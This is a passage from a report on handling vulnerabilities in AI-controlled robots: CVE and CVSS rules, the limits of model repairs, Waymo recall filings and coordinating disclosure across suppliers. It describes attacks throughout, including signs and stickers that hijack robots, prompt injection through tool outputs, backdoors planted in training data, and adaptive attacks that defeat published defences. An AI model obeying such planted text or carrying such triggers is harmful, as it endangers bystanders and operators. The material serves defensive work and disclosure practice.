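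Under the proposal, the maker publishes that statement in an expanded model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limits. A finder submits sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the maker rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the maker's confidential data. Samples from accepted reports are kept and rerun on later versions, because a flaw can return after an update.

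The retesting would suit robots well, but the card is a weak point because the maker writes it. The maker of a robot mower could state that the mower isn't designed for gardens with printed signs, and then a sign that sends it into the road would no longer count as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which extends the scope once enough people use a model in a way the card left out. But people who walk past a delivery robot never see its card, and the robot can still hit them in a situation the card excludes.

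### The case for one system

Other specialists want makers to handle model flaws through their existing channels. In July 2022, Georgetown University's research centre CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop for people from industry, universities and government. Most participants recommended that organisations experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI. Dempsey and Grotto argue in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that this would also make organisations more aware of the weaknesses in the AI they adopt.

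Two reporting systems would also cause a practical problem, because a finder who can't tell whether a fault is in the model or the cloud would have to guess where to report it.

Model flaws can count as vulnerabilities under the CVE Program's rules. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability to include behaviour that lets someone break a security policy, even an unwritten one. If the maker decides that its product has a vulnerability, numbering authorities should normally agree. The authorities may also count a product that someone has altered to include a backdoor, which could cover a model with hidden triggers. We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a podcast episode about an earlier version of the rules, describes how identifiers are assigned as technology neutral, including for AI.

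People who apply the rules haven't agreed on what this means in practice. The CVE Program (2025) reported in January that its AI working group had surveyed members on when they would assign an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models.

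NVIDIA, which publishes its own models, also wants CVE identifiers to go mainly to applications and software frameworks. According to Blockchain News' *CVE Allocation*, it argues that attacks such as adversarial prompts resemble vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition.

This dispute matters less for robots than for standalone models that people download. A robot is an application of a model, so an identifier can refer to the robot and its software version even if the cause lies in the model. Google's response to the calendar attack supports this approach, because the defences it described were mostly checks around the model. The robot's owner also needs to know which machine is affected, and may not know which model it uses.

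### Four hard cases

Suppose a sticker on a crate makes a warehouse robot drop its load. The owner never meant to let strangers control the gripper, so the behaviour fits the CVE definition. A numbering authority might refuse an identifier, because physical attacks generally don't count unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that protects against them. However, the rule's examples are theft, damage and access to the hardware. A sticker reaches the robot through its camera, like any other input, so the case for an identifier is stronger than in those examples.

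Under a similar rule, getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection method generally isn't a vulnerability. A sticker might therefore not qualify if it only evades an image filter, but it still should if it makes the robot drop a crate, whether or not there was a filter.

The security policy can be harder to identify. A warehouse robot has no reason to obey a sticker, but a delivery robot should obey a builder's sign that closes the pavement. Burbano and colleagues point out that in a household, a machine can demand proof of who is giving an instruction, but it can't do so in a public street. If the maker hasn't said whose signs the robot should follow, the maker and the finder can each claim that the policy supports them.

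Suppose a spoken phrase makes the robot drop its load 2% of the time. The CVE definition sets no minimum success rate. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 50% after 35 attempts and 87% after 100. An attacker who can stand near the robot all afternoon therefore has a usable attack. But a maker that tries the phrase 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing the robot drop its load, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce.

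The phrase counts as a vulnerability only if it changes how the robot behaves. If the robot drops one load in fifty with or without the phrase, that is a safety problem, but the phrase doesn't help an attacker.

In the third case, a robot misreads an unusual scene, such as a person carrying a large mirror, and nobody is trying to fool it. This mistake isn't a vulnerability, but it could be a flaw under the proposal by Cattell and colleagues if the maker says the robot can work among people. It should go to the engineers responsible for safety. It becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can recreate the scene. The maker may then need to treat it as both a safety problem and a security problem, because an attacker could cause every day an accident that happens by chance once a year.

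The last case is a weakness shared by every model of a type, such as a tendency to obey written text. Under the 2020 rules, a shared design got a single identifier if there was no secure way to use it. A single identifier would help administrators very little here, because it would apply to a huge range of products, none of which would have a patch. A category of weakness is more suitable. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of the kinds of error that lead to vulnerabilities, already has one for recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs badly.

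Individual robots could then receive their own identifiers when someone shows that the weakness can be exploited in them. Under current rules, numbering authorities should consider whether problems can be fixed independently, and two makers can usually protect their robots separately. A general warning also isn't enough, as the tests on the robot car show. With a sign to one side, the attack worked 93% of the time on one model and 42% on the other, and the team had designed a separate sign for each.

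### What does a usable report contain?

Besides the steps that reproduce the flaw, a report about a model has to show how often those steps work and under what conditions. The template by Cattell and colleagues asks for sample inputs and outputs, whether the error is a one-off or systematic, and how it contradicts the model card. A report about a machine needs more detail, as in this invented example of a sign that sends a mower through a gate:

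| Item | Example | Why the maker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Mower firmware and model version, or the date and time of each test if the model runs in the cloud | The maker may have changed the model since |
| Settings | Factory settings, with obstacle avoidance on | Another setting may prevent the attack |
| Attempts and successes | Left the garden in 21 of 60 runs | A single video can't show a rate |
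| Comparison runs | Left the garden in 0 of 60 runs with a blank sign | Shows that the words caused the behaviour |
| Physical set-up | Size and position of the sign, distance, angle, light and weather | Small changes can make the attack fail |
| Result | The mower drove into the road | A wrong answer from the model may not move the machine |

The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. With 21 successes in 60 runs, the measured rate is 35%, and the true rate is probably between 23% and 48%. Two successes in five runs would give a similar measured rate of 40%, but the true rate could be from about 5% to 85%. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals and assume that the runs are independent.

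Whether a trick works can depend on the conditions. Burbano and colleagues showed the model signs with the same word in different colours, and it obeyed one version and ignored another. They also designed signs for one camera view of a landing site, which worked 84% of the time on the images they were made for but only 48% of the time on new ones. A maker that tests a sign from a slightly different angle could wrongly conclude that the report is false.

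Users of cloud models often can't see which version they are using, and a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after an update. The finder should therefore save the inputs, the outputs and a video of each run. The maker needs the sign that tricked the model to test a fix, but a public advisory can leave it out.

### Severity scores and injuries

Makers often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10, to help decide which reports to handle first. The base score in version 3.1, which Spring and colleagues examined, depends on how easy the attack is and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Broadly, these three cover whether an attacker can read, alter or block something, but not whether the attack can hurt someone.

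Suppose one flaw lets a stranger within Bluetooth range stop a mower's blades, leaving the grass uncut, and another lets the stranger start the blades while the owner is cleaning them. If the scorer treats the first as a complete loss of availability and the second as a complete loss of integrity, both score 6.5, which is lower than the 8.8 for full control of a Bluetooth photo printer.

CVSS can also overrate model flaws. Spring and colleagues scored the CERT/CC notice about gradient descent and got the maximum of 10.0. CVSS users have to assume a reasonable worst case. Because the algorithm could be part of anything, Spring and colleagues included a car crash, which they counted as a loss of availability. They doubted that the score was sensible and noted existing complaints that CVSS fits robots and medical devices badly. If almost every model flaw scores above 9, a maker can't use the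 scores to decide which one to repair first.

CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, lets users record a risk of injury, but not in the base score, which is the number advisories usually quote. CVSS also has no entry for an attack's success rate. In version 3.1, attack complexity is either low or high, which is too coarse to distinguish a phrase that tricks the model one time in fifty from a sign that tricks it nine times in ten.

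Nassi and colleagues used a different scale, adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. It rates financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy separately, and the worst of the four ratings becomes the impact rating. A life-threatening attack, such as hijacking a moving car, gets the highest safety rating. Opening someone's windows gets the second-highest, because a burglar could climb in. They rated the overall risk of the window attack as critical, but only because they gave it the top rating for privacy.

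For robots, this improves on the CVSS base score, because a danger to life is enough to put a flaw in the top impact category. But the likelihood estimate uses factors such as the attacker's skill, equipment and preparation time, and leaves out the share of attempts that succeed. A maker would have to add that from the finder's report.

### Which bounty programmes exclude model behaviour?

A bounty programme pays finders for reports that fall within its published scope. As of 2024, according to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's AI programme excluded prompt injection unless it gave access to privileged information from other users. If a robot maker copied that rule, it would reject a report that a sign can make a robot arm hit someone, because the attack doesn't expose other users' information. OpenAI's programme on the bounty platform Bugcrowd covered flaws in infrastructure. Companies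 revise these scopes, so finders need to check the current version.

Google handled the calendar attack through its AI Vulnerability Rewards Program, so at least one large company has dealt with a model's behaviour through its normal reporting channel.

If two companies each exclude a problem, its finder can be left with nobody to report it to. Cattell and colleagues suggest that a company releasing a language model without protections could declare prompt injection out of scope, on the grounds that whoever builds a product with the model should add the defences. If a robot maker rents that model and, like AgiBot, excludes third-party services, both companies can reject a report about the same sign. The finder may then publish the finding, as academic researchers who attack models have often done.

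## How does a model update differ from a firmware patch?

A firmware patch replaces code that engineers have identified as faulty, and they can usually check that the old attack no longer works. A model update lowers the chance that the machine misbehaves, often without anyone knowing which part of the model was responsible. It can also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw. This makes it hard to say when a maker fixed a model flaw, and some disclosure deadlines run from that date.

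### A firmware patch, step by step

To patch a robot mower that accepts driving commands from any nearby phone, an engineer traces the fault to the code that handles new connections, adds a check that the owner has paired the phone, and builds a new version, say 4.2.1. Testers repeat the reported attack, which should now fail every time, and confirm that the owner's phone can still control the mower.

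The maker then digitally signs the firmware, and the mower checks the signature before installing the update. A well-designed mower writes the new version to a spare area of memory, restarts from it, and goes back to the old version if the restart fails. Afterwards it reports its version number to the maker.

Scanning tools rely on the version number too. Spring and colleagues explain that a CVE record usually describes a vulnerable product by its versions, for example "versions 3.2.9 and earlier".

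Firmware patches sometimes fail because an engineer blocks one route to the faulty code and misses another. But someone can then usually find the lines that explain the failure.

### Four ways to repair a model

Suppose the mower drives through the garden gate because it follows an instruction on a printed sign. The maker has four main options. The times below are rough guesses for a small manufacturer.

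| Repair | What changes | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program checks camera images for suspicious text | Days | It may miss a sign with different wording |
| New instructions | The text that tells the model its job and limits | Days | The model may still follow the sign |
| Further training | The numbers inside the model, using examples of signs to ignore | Weeks | Other behaviour may change |
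| Replacement | The whole model | Months, if a supplier has to provide it | The maker has to test everything again |

The maker can also leave the model unchanged and limit what an attacker can learn or achieve. According to Cattell and colleagues, the first CVE identifier for a problem caused by a machine-learning model led to restrictions on the information available through the product's programming interface. For the mower, the equivalent might be ordinary code that stops the wheels at the edge of the garden, regardless of the model's output.

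*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a firmware patch. Developers typically release major model updates only once or twice a year, so customers can wait months for a fix to a known problem. The proposed patch is a short sequence of trained numbers that the customer's computer places in front of every input. It makes the old model behave more like a safer one without changing the old model itself. In tests on several language models, these patches reduced toxic language, gender bias and harmful answers about as well as switching to a safer model. The tests didn't include robots or hostile signs.

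A patch like this could have a version number and a signature, which would solve some of the record-keeping problems. The maker would still have to measure how often the attack works.

### The two repairs compared

| | Firmware patch | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the cause | Engineers can usually point to the faulty code | The cause may be in the training data, the instructions or the model as a whole |
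| Proving the repair | Repeat the attack and inspect the changed code | Measure how often old and new attacks work |
| Side effects | Mostly in functions connected to the changed code | Possible anywhere in the model's behaviour |
| Delivery | A signed file for each machine | A server change, or a model file that can be many gigabytes |
| Rollback | Reinstall the old version, if the machine allows it | Restore the old model, including the flaw |
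| What outsiders learn by comparing versions | The changed code points to the flaw | The changed numbers reveal little, but tests of both versions can show what behaves differently |

The cause can be especially hard to locate when an attacker has planted the flaw. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few altered demonstrations in a robot's training data can link an ordinary-looking object to a dangerous action. The link can survive training and go unnoticed in normal tests because nothing in them triggers it. Storing the result of an attack as legitimate experience can then reinforce the bad behaviour. A maker that retrains the model without finding the altered data may therefore put the flaw back.

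In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of repairing small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They collected dangerous requests that each model had answered and applied four repair methods that adjust the model's internal signals while it runs. They then tested the repaired models on reworded versions of those requests and on harmless requests with similar words or structure.

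On Llama 3.1 8B, one method raised the refusal rate for dangerous requests from 31% to about 82%, but the share of similar harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97% to 71%. A maker that checked only the model's score on a general knowledge test would have missed this drop, because that score barely changed. On a different model, another method raised refusals of dangerous requests from 40% to 93%, while answers to harmless ones fell only from 99% to 94%. These were text models, but a delivery robot trained to ignore hostile signs might similarly ignore a builder's sign that closes the pavement.

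A maker may want to undo an update, for example because of its side effects. With firmware, attackers can also go back to a vulnerable version, so many devices refuse older firmware. With a model, the maker may have to choose between a new version that stops for every sign and an old one that follows instructions written on them. If the model runs on a server, that choice applies to every owner at once.

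Comparing the old and new versions of a model reveals less about what was fixed than comparing two versions of firmware, because further training can slightly change millions of numbers in the model. Outsiders who have both versions can still give them the same inputs and look for differences in their outputs, but they usually lose access to the old version of a cloud model when the maker replaces it. A flaw may therefore stay secret longer after a model repair than after a firmware patch, particularly when the model runs only on the maker's servers.

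### Offline machines and downloaded models

Some factory robots never connect to the internet, so a technician has to bring the update. A new model may also be too large for the robot's memory or too slow on its processor. The small patches that Arif and colleagues propose would help. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the patch adds about 200,000, or 0.003%. At two bytes each, that is about 0.4 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

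The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version but can't change or withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded, and may not know which robots use them. Each robot maker has to notice the new version, repeat any training it did on the old one, and test the result. Anyone who wants to study the flaw can keep the old version indefinitely.

### When the update system has the flaw

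Anyone who can forge an update can replace any software on the machine, including the model. The NVD entry for CVE-2026-1442 describes such a weakness in Unitree's robots. Unitree encrypts its firmware updates, but attackers can obtain the key material that protects the encryption and could then alter an update that the robot would still accept.

A signature shows who made an update, and the maker can keep the private signing key off the robot, so nobody can extract it by taking a robot apart. Encryption hides the update's contents, but relying on it is much riskier because the robot must contain or obtain the key to decrypt the file.

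When the record appeared in February 2026, nobody had publicly documented a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. That limits the immediate danger, though an attacker might persuade an owner to install a file that looks genuine. The weakness also helps people study patches, since anyone who can decrypt two updates can compare them.

This flaw is awkward to repair because the new checks have to reach existing robots through the old update system. An attacker who already controls a robot could make it report that it has installed the repair when it hasn't. The NVD entry lists Go1 and Go2 models without giving firmware versions, so owners can't use it to tell whether a particular version is safe.

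### How many clean tests make a fix?

Suppose the mower's maker retrains the model and tests the sign 300 times, and the mower stays in the garden every time. If the trials are independent and the attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The maker can therefore rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the attack could still succeed nearly 1% of the time.

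If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance is the same if the attacker puts one sign outside each of 100 gardens.

| Trials with no successes | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | More than 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
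| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

If each trial with a real mower takes two minutes, 300 trials take ten hours and 6,000 take more than eight days without a break. A small maker is unlikely to run 6,000 trials for every report. Simulation is faster, but a simulated sign may not look like a printed sign in the rain.

Fewer trials can still show that an update helped. In the earlier example, the sign worked in 21 of 60 runs, which suggested a true rate between 23% and 48%. If it works in none of 60 runs after the update, the rate is probably below 5%. That is good evidence that the update mitigates the flaw, but it doesn't show that the maker has removed the flaw.

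Even these figures are optimistic. If the maker runs all 300 trials on one sunny afternoon with the same sign, it has mostly tested one set of conditions. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and changes the wording, the angle or the time of day. A test with fixed signs can't measure how much this raises the success rate.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers gave AI models 100 invented tasks that required software tools. The tools came from a collection that included controls for lights, thermostats and household appliances. The attacker could plant text in the data that a tool returned, and succeeded only if the model then made a specific, unrelated tool call. A team of 16 AI agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each task.

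When those agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, they never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in the first 150 tries at any of the 100 tasks. If those tries are treated as 15,000 independent trials, the success rate would be below 0.02%, and the chance of breaking a given task within 150 tries would be less than 3%. But when the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they broke 13 of the tasks within 150 tries and 34 within 320, even though the model under attack had not changed. The researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model, so the complete product may be harder to attack.

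### How well have repairs to models held?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had success rates near zero. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. One defence repeats the owner's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks on defences of this type succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

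A defence can also hold for a long time and then fail. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model lasted between 247 and 277 rounds of attack before failing. A maker that stopped testing after 200 rounds could have declared the problem fixed. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It is easier to write a filter that protects a secret than one that recognises a dangerous movement, but the result supports using checks outside the model, such as the code that stops the mower's wheels at the edge of the garden.

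Replacing the model can help considerably. With the full 320 tries, the strongest attackers failed on 66% of tasks against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 10% or less against three earlier Flash models. Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper ones, so their age explains only part of the difference. Against three open-weight models, the attackers failed on 1% of tasks. A robot maker that uses an open-weight model should probably not wait for the model's developer to solve the problem.

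Old weaknesses don't disappear from every model at the same time. Researchers reported in 2023 that requests in less widely used languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested newer models in Hausa, a West African language. GPT-5.1 was still less safe in Hausa than in English, while Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally badly in both.

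*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes a retest after the researchers had disclosed an attack and the models had changed. The attack was much weaker on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol but still worked some of the time. Error messages showed that two older attacks failed because a filter blocked them before they reached the model. Without those messages, an outsider might have concluded that the model itself had become resistant.

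Most repairs to models are therefore better described as mitigations, even when the maker has retrained or replaced the model. They can still be worth having, because an attack that works once in a thousand attempts is much less useful than one that works every third time, especially if the attacker has to stand beside the machine.

### One recall in full

US road-safety rules already require companies to document some repairs to self-driving software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that passed stopped school buses. No attacker was involved, so the fault wasn't a vulnerability, but the filing shows how a change in a machine's behaviour can be recorded publicly.

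A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the company's cars predicted what other road users would do, which made older features behave dangerously. Those features keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The features had not caused this problem before.

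| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and write a software change |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the change outside the normal schedule |
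| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the filing |

The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It owned all the vehicles, so it had no other owners to notify, and no car had to visit a workshop. The public filing came 23 days after the last car received the update.

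The filing gives the affected releases, the number of vehicles and the cause of the fault, which is more than many robot advisories contain. It says Waymo successfully validated the change but doesn't give the number of tests or the failure rate before and after. It also mentions that the safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison can help readers judge the risk, but it doesn't show whether the fault is gone.

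The missing test results soon mattered, because Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the issue. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, because the rollout continued until 17 November. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

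The staged rollout can't explain the later incidents. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November 2026 the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to review whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

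The later incidents may have a different cause, and NHTSA wants to determine whether they do. But a year after the update, it still can't say whether the update worked. Waymo owns the cars and has detailed records from them. A researcher with one robot and no access to the maker's data would find it much harder to tell whether an update had worked.

### Restrictions before repairs

In two other Waymo recalls, the company reduced the danger before it had repaired the software. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into a flooded section of road, and the same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where flooding was likely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an "interim remedy" and says the company is still developing the final one.

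The other recall shows that an early repair can be too narrow. In April 2026, several cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all cars capable of driverless operation received new software between 16 and 29 June.

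Recall filings can appear at different stages of a repair. NHTSA dates Waymo's report on the construction zones to 12 June, four days before the software update began. Waymo's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) came out in May 2025 and covered software that predated a November 2024 release. Such filings are therefore a good record of what a company changed, but they don't reliably warn people while a fault is still present.

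### Rules that plan for updates

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for road vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. A carmaker must have an approved system for managing updates and must record the software versions before and after each one. Before release, the carmaker must check which vehicles the update suits and whether it affects safety or any function that regulators have approved. If the update affects an approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the old version or enter a safe state.

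A similar rule for robots would at least let finders establish which software a machine was running on a given day. But the regulation sets no minimum number of attacks that a new model must resist before the maker can call a flaw fixed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the data and training it will use, the tests each update must pass and the risks involved. If a later update stays within the plan and passes those tests, the maker doesn't need a new approval for it. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

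Suppose a maker of powered exoskeletons for patients expects to retrain the model that recognises when the wearer wants to stand up. It could agree with the FDA in advance on how many wrong movements the new version may make in a set of tests. The maker then can't relax the standard as a disclosure deadline approaches. The agreement is less useful for a kind of attack nobody foresaw, because it may not include a suitable test.

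### What starts and stops the disclosure clock?

Most disclosure windows begin when the maker receives the report, and there is good reason to keep that rule for model flaws. Some attacks work only rarely, so if the window began only when the maker reproduced the attack, a maker that tried 20 times without success could delay it indefinitely.

The end is harder, as a possible history of the mower's sign shows. All the numbers are invented.

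| Day | Maker's action | Original sign works | New signs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the report | 21 of 60 runs | Not tested |
| 5 | Adds a filter on its server | 0 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| 50 | Retrains the model | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| 70 | Replaces the model for unrelated reasons | Not tested | Not tested |

If a filter counts as a fix, the maker finishes on day 5, although an attacker who rewords the sign still succeeds one time in five. If only a retrained model counts, the maker finishes on day 50. But retraining does not guarantee a better fix, because a badly retrained model could be worse than a good filter.

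A measured threshold makes more sense, provided it covers new signs as well as the original and allows for chance. Two successful attacks in 300 runs is a rate of 0.7%, which is below a limit of 1%, but the true rate could still be about 2%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the maker would need about 630 runs with no more than two successful attacks. The right limit also depends on the harm, since a mower that enters a flower bed 1% of the time is less worrying than one that enters a road.

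The dispute matters less under a strict patch-or-publish rule, which fixes the publication date, than under a policy that adds time after a patch. Anthropic, for example, has generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and is cutting this to 30. If a filter counts as the patch, that period could run out before the maker has retrained the model. Waymo's separation of interim and final remedies is a sensible way to avoid this confusion. A maker could give the finder the date and test results for each repair, and the two could then agree on which date counts.

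The finder may also be unable to check what changed. Suppose the maker replaces the cloud model on day 40, and the sign in the report stops working on day 41. The new model may ignore signs in general, or a filter may recognise only that sign. A finder who hasn't saved evidence from the old model may struggle to prove that the flaw existed.

The simplest solution is for the maker to keep the old model in a test system and let the finder compare it with the new one. If the maker refuses, the finder can test new signs and publish the dates when the attack worked and when it failed. When the model runs on the robot itself, the finder can keep one robot offline with the old version.

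The unrelated model replacement on day 70 is easy to overlook because the maker and the finder may both have closed the case by then. But nobody has tested whether the new model obeys signs. The maker needs to repeat the tests each time it changes the model, even after the advisory is public.

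## Who has to be told when several companies supply one machine?

Someone who finds a flaw should first tell the company that sells the machine, and also the company that trained the model if its name is public. Those companies then have to pass the report on, because usually neither can protect every affected machine alone. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to report flaws in a component to its supplier. The people who run the machines can act fastest, but they often learn about a flaw last, and warnings to them depend much more on custom.

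### One flaw and six parties

Suppose a supermarket chain owns 300 delivery robots and pays another company to operate them. The robots use a model that its developer published for anyone to download. A different company, the adapter, retrained the model to understand street scenes. The robot maker runs the adapted model on servers rented from a cloud host. A researcher then discovers that a printed sign can make a robot cross a road against a red light.

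Only the robot maker's name is on the machine, so the researcher reports the flaw to the maker. The maker spends two weeks reproducing the flaw and ruling out its own code. The company that adapted the model then takes another two weeks to find that the original model makes the same mistake. The model developer hears about the flaw on day 28, which leaves it 62 days if the researcher's deadline for publishing is 90 days, or two days if the deadline is 30.

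| Party | What it can do about the cause | How it can limit the harm | When it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Install a better model once one exists | Add code that stops the robot at every kerb | Day 0 |
| Adapter | Retrain its own version | Advise customers to stop using that version | Day 14 |
| Model developer | Train a new version, but not change downloaded copies | Warn the customers it knows about | Day 28 |
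| Cloud host | Nothing | Help the maker suspend the service | Perhaps never |
| Fleet operator | Nothing | Change routes or add human supervisors | When the maker warns it, or on publication |
| Supermarket chain | Nothing | Suspend deliveries | Usually after the operator |

The same companies then have to pass a better model back along the chain. Meanwhile, the operator could have kept the robots away from road crossings within an hour of a phone call.

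These roles depend on the flaw. If an attacker could take over the robots through an error in the rented servers' own software, only the cloud host could repair it, and the model developer wouldn't need to know.

### How one report becomes dozens

An adapted model usually keeps many of the original's weaknesses, and separately trained models can share weaknesses because their developers use similar data and methods. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that a failure in one AI system may therefore transfer to others, and that several parties may be able to mitigate it.

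If five companies adapt the same model, each supplies four robot makers, and each maker has three fleet operators, the sign concerns 86 companies, including the model's developer. The 60 fleet operators can only limit the harm, while the other 26 companies can change a model or the code around it. A similar weakness in a competitor's model could double the total.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, people who report AI flaws often tell only one company. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, says they don't check other companies' products for the same weakness.

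A flaw also doesn't necessarily affect every related product. In the robot-car tests by Burbano and colleagues, signs fooled one model far more often than the other. A company that receives a warning has to test its own machine. Until then, it is bound by the embargo without knowing whether it has anything to repair.

### Each new party can leak

Suppose, for illustration, that each party that knows about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it in any 30-day period, independently of the others. With n parties and an embargo of m periods, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿᵐ.

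| Parties told | Chance of a leak in 30 days | Chance of a leak in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 6 | 6% | 17% |
| 26 | 23% | 54% |
| 86 | 58% | 93% |

Real companies differ far more than this. A large company may have hundreds of employees and contractors who can read incoming reports, and one careless recipient is enough to leak one. The link to the private report on the Unitree Go2 leaked even though the finders had sent it to only one company.

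One response is to tell people in stages. If the 26 companies that can repair something learn of the vulnerability on day 0 and the 60 operators learn of it only in the last week, the chance of a leak within 90 days falls from 93% to about 60%. But the operators run their robots for 83 days without knowing about the danger.

A robot maker can reduce this problem by sending operators an instruction without the reason for it. For example, "Keep the robots away from road crossings until further notice" protects pedestrians without mentioning signs. Some operators will ignore an unexplained instruction that costs them money, so the maker may have to enforce it by changing the robots' permitted routes on its server.

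### Coordination among many companies

Older guidance on disclosure mostly assumed one finder and one maker. Security Magazine reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, updated its guidelines to deal with flaws that affect many companies at once. The two-party approach had dealt poorly with complications such as third-party software and open-source development.

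FIRST advises finders to use a coordinator when appropriate. For the delivery robots, a coordinator could contact the five adapters, ask each for a list of its customers, and propose one publication date to everyone. Competitors may also be more willing to share customer lists with a neutral body than with each other. But the coordinator can't enforce the date, and if one robot maker publishes early, it also reveals the vulnerability in the other 19 makers' robots.

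CERT/CC has been designing a common language for such cases. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, sets out a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, that follows three processes for each participant:

- Report management covers what the participant is doing with the report. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023) lists the stages as intake, validation, prioritisation, action and closure.
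- Embargo management covers whether the parties have proposed, accepted, changed or ended an embargo.
- Case state covers the flaw itself, including whether a fix is ready, whether the public knows, and whether anyone has seen attacks.

Each process is a finite-state machine, with a fixed list of possible states and rules for moving between them. In the delivery-robot case, the model developer might have closed its report while the adapter is still validating its own and the robot maker is working on a repair. With a shared record of these states, the robot maker could see that the developer's work is finished but its own robots are still vulnerable. Everyone would also see any attack that occurred before the embargo ended, which would be a reason to reconsider the embargo.

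Vultron is federated, so each organisation could run its own system and exchange messages with the others, much as separate email providers do. That would suit a supply chain where no company wants a competitor to hold all the records. CERT/CC has published prototype code, but Vultron is still a research project, and CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* describes it as "not yet ready for production use".

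Better software would solve only part of the problem, because someone at a robot maker still has to read the standard message that gives an embargo's end date. CERT/CC describes multi-party disclosure as primarily coordination among people, so the protocol also covers how participants should behave.

### What CERT/CC has learned from AI cases

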